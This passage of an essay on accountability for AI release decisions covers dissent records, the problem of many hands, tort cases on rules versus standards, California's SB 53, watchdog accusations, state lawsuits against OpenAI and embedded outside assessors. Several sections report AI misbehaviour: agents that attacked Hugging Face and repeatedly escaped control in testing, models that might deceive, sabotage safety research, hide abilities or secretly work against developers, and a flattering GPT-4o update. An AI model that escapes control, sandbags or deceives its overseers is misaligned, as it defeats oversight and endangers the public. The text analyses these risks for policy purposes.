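But companies have a strong reason not to keep written records of dissent. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits in California against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes the groups' claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early "despite internal warnings". Lawyers look for written warnings in such cases, so a cautious company might tell staff to raise doubts by phone. A law requiring a written dissent for every major release would make records harder to avoid. A missing record would then count against the company, and a dissent would not look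 like proof of recklessness, because every release would have one. A court could focus on how well the company had answered the dissent.

### The problem of many hands

Even with good records, investigators may find that no individual did anything very wrong. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980.

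Suppose a company accepts a 5% chance that a release will cause serious harm, and a new model starts with a 2% chance. One employee chooses test requests that are slightly too easy, and another grades half-finished attacks as harmless. An engineer cuts elicitation short, a manager gives outside testers less time, and an executive postpones a monitoring tool. If each choice adds one percentage point, the risk rises to 7%, above the company's limit. Each of the five can truthfully say that their choice alone would have raised the risk only to 3%, which is within the limit.

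One response is to blame the person at the top, who may not have known about any of the five choices. Another is to blame the organisation as a whole, which gives individuals little reason to act differently next time. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed, what they could have known, and how free they were to act differently. For example, if the manager who cut the testers' time knew that the elicitation was already incomplete, she has more to answer for than someone who knew only about their own part.

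Many people contribute to a release decision, whether it relies on a fixed test or a committee. The people behind a test make their choices over a longer period, and some may have left before the model existed. Committee members decide together, but each can claim to have relied on the others. Naming a decision-maker helps in both cases if the job includes asking how much risk everyone else's choices create in total.

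### Rules and standards in court

Courts have long had to choose between setting a fixed rule and asking whether someone behaved reasonably. In *Baltimore and Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the US Supreme Court heard the case of a truck driver killed by a train at a crossing where he could not see the line until he was very close. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out to look. He thought once the proper conduct was clear, courts should make it a permanent rule instead of leaving it to juries.

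The rule lasted seven years in this form. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), a driver stopped at a crossing where parked railway wagons blocked his view. He listened, heard nothing, drove on, and was hit by a train. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out to look would have been useless, because a train could have arrived by the time the driver was back in his seat and moving. In some places, getting out would be dangerous. The Court limited Holmes's rule and held that a jury should decide whether the driver had been careful enough.

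Holmes had taken a precaution that might make sense at one crossing and applied it to all of them. An AI company does something similar when it uses a test written for a chatbot on an agent that can work alone for days. But under Cardozo's solution, a driver approaching a crossing cannot know what a jury will later consider careful.

Following the usual practice of an industry is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. They had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings that would have sent them into harbour. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI company could be careless even if it ran every test its competitors ran. A court could treat AI differently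 from trains and tugs, but these cases show why passing a standard test might not protect a company from a lawsuit.

The choice between the two approaches also depends on cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards such as "take reasonable care" cost more to interpret and apply. Suppose a detailed release test costs $1 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each model. A standard costs $100,000 to write, but for each release lawyers and experts spend $100,000 working out what it requires. The two cost the same after ten releases:

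1,000,000 + 10 × 10,000 = 100,000 + 10 × 100,000

If the test goes out of date after four major releases, it costs $1.04 million in total, while the standard costs $500,000. For 100 routine updates, the test costs $2 million and the standard costs $10.1 million. A regulator might therefore write fixed tests for small updates and use a broader standard for models that can do something new.

Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards for a standard. He adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. This is an advantage of fixed tests, because a company that knows the requirements can comply before anyone is hurt.

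### What the law requires in late 2026

California's advanced AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, according to Fortune (2026). They must generally tell state regulators within 15 days if unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over it leads to injuries or damage. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

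The law largely lets each company decide what its framework contains. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, says in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company must then follow the rules it chose, and it must not make misleading statements about whether it does. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At $20 billion a year, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

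New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Gallagher, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accept much the same duties. OpenAI's framework is its public summary of the fuller document that the code requires. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI also commits to updating its report on a model's risks if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting those risks no longer hold, for example after a serious incident.

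Gallagher criticises this system because the companies control both the rules and most of the checking. She says Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them, and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the binding framework, because the framework requires so little. Gallagher would prefer someone else to write the standards, as an independent board does for American company accounts. She also reports the opposing view of the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to specify the best methods. A lack of methods is another obstacle to better auditing. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that the outside audits and tests for severe risks in an OpenAI proposal for regulation relied on methods that do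 not exist yet.

SB 53 also leaves out many wrong releases. It defines catastrophic risks as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Neither the attack on the clinics nor OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would clearly qualify.

### Did OpenAI break its own rules?

The Midas Project has more than once accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The earlier dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and its first at the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

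OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the wording of its policy "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI cited indirect tests as evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and said its experts' judgement had confirmed them, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy.

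OpenAI's interpretation may have been sincere, but the company published its clarification when it released the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had always read its policy this way or chose the reading that permitted the launch. If it had clarified the policy a month earlier, the rule's meaning would have been clear before the release, though people could still have argued about whether the rule was good.

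In September 2026 the Midas Project made a simpler accusation against OpenAI. The company's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation, the fourth risk it covers. Forlini found no tiers in the safety reports for three later releases (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra). OpenAI had instead assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it complied with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

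The Midas Project can make this accusation because anyone can check whether a rating is missing. OpenAI may be able to defend itself because its framework commits it to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory. Under the framework, whether a model has reached a threshold also depends partly on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A court would have to decide whether these words permit OpenAI to give no ratings at all. If they do, OpenAI obeyed the law, but the public learned less about the models than it could have expected from the table of tiers.

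### The lawsuits

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an insecure environment, failed to follow its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", in effect claiming that it resulted from error rather than bad luck.

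According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet decided the case.

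The suit is mainly about how OpenAI tests models, not how it decides to release them. The state acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models, but complains that it removes them during experiments. The case bears on accountability for releases because that accountability depends on whether a forum can get answers. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) adds that the state had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will continue to share information.

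Other suits attack the release of ChatGPT more directly. Florida sued in June 2026, claiming that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Fischer 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*). Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI misled users about how well it had tested ChatGPT for safety (Outlook India, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*). If a court agreed, OpenAI could be liable for what it said about its tests, even if the tests were reasonable. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) notes that the allegations do not by themselves establish liability, and quotes Pusateri as saying that "no system is perfect" and that OpenAI would keep improving its protections.

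These suits also show how lawyers proceed when many parties may share responsibility. Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Altman, PPC Land (2026) reports, and its Attorney General wants the court to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". West Virginia sued eight OpenAI companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Suing them all avoids guessing who was responsible, but the court may still have to work it out.

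Florida's claims include negligence and strict liability. To prove negligence, the state has to show that OpenAI was careless, so the company's tests, reasons and internal warnings matter. Under strict liability, a company can have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took great care. Strict liability largely spares courts from deciding whether harm came from error or bad luck, and it gives companies a reason to reduce risks that no rule mentions. It could also lead them to hold back a greater number of useful systems, since nobody sues a company for not releasing one.

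### Assessors inside the company

Lawsuits come after the harm and can take years. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from four outside organisations examine its work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the agreement supports OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and METR will study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

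Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks of access from early December, including to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It controls the content of its report, though OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

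Apollo has similar terms. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could matter a great deal for a release decision, because a conversation may be the only evidence that someone raised a doubt before a launch. Apollo can at least say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

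In Bovens's terms, the assessors can ask questions and reach a judgement, but OpenAI has only a limited obligation to answer. The assessors cannot stop a release or fine the company. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, made a similar objection in May, when the White House was considering reviews of new models that would not necessarily block their release. Hatheway argued that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. This claim is a little too strong for the assessors at OpenAI, because bad publicity is also a consequence. But the company can limit that publicity by removing the evidence that would make a critical report convincing.

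Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on findings the public never sees. The committee's independence therefore matters a great deal. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring, cites the Hugging Face attack as one of the warning signs that the nonprofit may not be supervising the business independently enough.

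In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give assessors the same access as employees. thezvi thinks OpenAI has fallen well short of this, since the assessors cannot use its internal chat system and can talk only to certain people. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also say the terms are a retreat from the promise and make it easy for the company to hide things. thezvi still considers the assessments worthwhile, but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a question the Midas Project keeps raising. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect the company's release decisions.
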